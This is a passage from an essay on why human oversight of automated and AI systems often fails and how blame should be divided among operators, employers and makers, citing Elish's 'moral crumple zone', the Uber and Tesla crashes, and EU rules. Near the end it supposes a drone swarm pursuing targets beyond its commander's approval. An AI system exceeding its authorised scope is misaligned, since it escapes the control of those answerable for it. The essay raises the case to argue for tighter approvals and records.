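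Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, agrees that oversight policies often fail to prevent harm, but seeks the remedy in relationships between people. Professionals learn to judge a system partly by arguing with colleagues, and Banks warns that confident AI output may discourage them from asking for a second opinion. Professionals also need developers who will act on what they find. For example, a caseworker who notices that a program always misreads seasonal wages can correct individual files, but only the developer can fix the program.

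### Contesting a decision

Defenders of human oversight can reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several, including giving reasons for a decision, treating the affected person with dignity and making someone accountable. EU data protection law reflects such purposes. When it allows a fully automated decision with serious effects under a contract or with a person's consent, that person can ask for human intervention, give her view and contest the result.

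One of the 70 claimants might bring a payslip that the program never saw. The caseworker then doesn't have to find the error herself, because the claimant has pointed it out. The caseworker can also be questioned in court about her reasons.

This is a good argument for giving people someone to appeal to, but it doesn't show that routine review makes the program safe. Many of the 70 may never appeal because they are ill, ashamed or unaware that they can, and an appeal comes too late for a patient whose collapsed lung nobody noticed. An agency can therefore accept Green's demand for evidence and still have a person hear objections, as long as it doesn't claim that this person protects against errors nobody reports.

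### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sarah Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), set out what an overseer needs in order to reduce risk:

- **Power to act**: she can change what the system does or prevent its effects.
- **Access to the facts**: she can learn what matters about the system and the situation.
- **Self-control**: she can direct her own attention and actions, which exhaustion or fear may prevent.
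- **Fitting intentions**: she wants to do what the role is for.

Article 14 covers power through its provisions on the override and the stop button, and access through its clauses on understanding the system. Its clause on automation bias partly addresses self-control, but knowing about a bias doesn't keep a tired person alert. The article doesn't address intentions. A radiologist whose manager ranks her by the number of reports she releases has a reason not to hold any back, even if the hospital has met every requirement in the article.

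Sterz and colleagues also argue that an overseer is effective exactly when she is morally responsible for the outcome and has fitting intentions. If they are right, an organisation can't make someone morally responsible just by naming her the overseer. If she lacks the power, the facts or the self-control, the oversight is ineffective and it is unfair to blame her for its failure.

### The moral crumple zone

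Organisations may blame her anyway. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish wrote in a 2019 paper, quoted by The Straits Times, that the nearest human in a complex automated system may bear "the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the whole system fails. One of Elish's examples is the crew of Air France Flight 447.

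The same thing could happen in an office. The column mentions reports that Amazon requires more senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. If the changes arrive faster than a senior engineer can read them, she can be blamed for any faults, but her approval does little to prevent them.

The criminal case over the Tempe crash is a useful test of the idea. Prosecutors charged the safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. In 2019 a prosecutor had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had settled privately with members of Elaine Herzberg's family.

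Vasquez had a brake pedal and a view of the road, so she had some power to intervene. Her phone use is hard to reconcile with the purpose of her job. It is less clear whether she had enough self-control, because the work was monotonous and Uber did little to keep its operators alert.

The case therefore fits Elish's idea only in part. Vasquez deserved some of the blame, but only she was convicted of a crime, even though Uber's software, staffing and supervision also contributed to the crash. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury weighed her share of the blame against the company's. A driver in the Volvo study who watched the road and still trusted the car would fit the idea better.

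A civil court can divide the blame between a system's user and its maker. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami considered a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver using Tesla's Autopilot had reached for a dropped phone. The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla, which said it would appeal.

### Operator, employer and maker

A fair assignment would hold each party responsible for what it could foresee and change:

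| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Her attention and decisions, within the conditions she is given | Ignoring the task, approving what she knows she hasn't checked, or not reporting that she can't keep up |
| Employer | Workload, staffing, training, incentives and the decision to deploy | Relying on oversight it hasn't tested, or continuing after a poor result |
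| Maker | Design, displays, warnings and information about limits | Hiding known faults, or relying on a human response that it hasn't shown people can make |

Boeing's three-second assumption about pilots on the 737 MAX belongs in the last row. The law is shifting more responsibility to makers. For products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, new EU liability rules will let people injured by defective software claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence.

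To judge an operator, an investigator can ask whether a colleague with similar training would probably have done the same. Safety specialists call this the substitution test, and an investigator can answer it using tests with seeded errors. Suppose a radiologist releases a false "normal" report, and the hospital's tests show that her colleagues miss 28 of 40 similar reports at the same workload. Punishing her would make little sense, and the hospital should answer for still relying on a check it knew usually failed. If her colleagues miss only two of the 40 and she was watching a film, much more of the blame is hers. The test can also excuse a bad habit that everyone shares, so if most operators look at their phones, the investigator should ask why their employer allowed it.

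The official quoted by NOTUS placed responsibility for lawful military use with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The statement rightly excludes the software but doesn't mention its maker, which can be held responsible. The White House memorandum requires that no company be able to disable a military AI system, or materially change it without the government's approval. A maker with no power to stop a weapon shouldn't be held responsible for failing to stop it, but it should still be held responsible for a defect it knew about when it delivered the weapon.

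Commanders need equally clear limits on what they have approved. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones pursue individual tanks and one attack breaks the laws of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. The commander could settle this beforehand by limiting the approval to a set area and time. The drones would also have to record what they detected and when they chose each target. Without that record, investigators may know who gave the approval but not whether the drones exceeded it.
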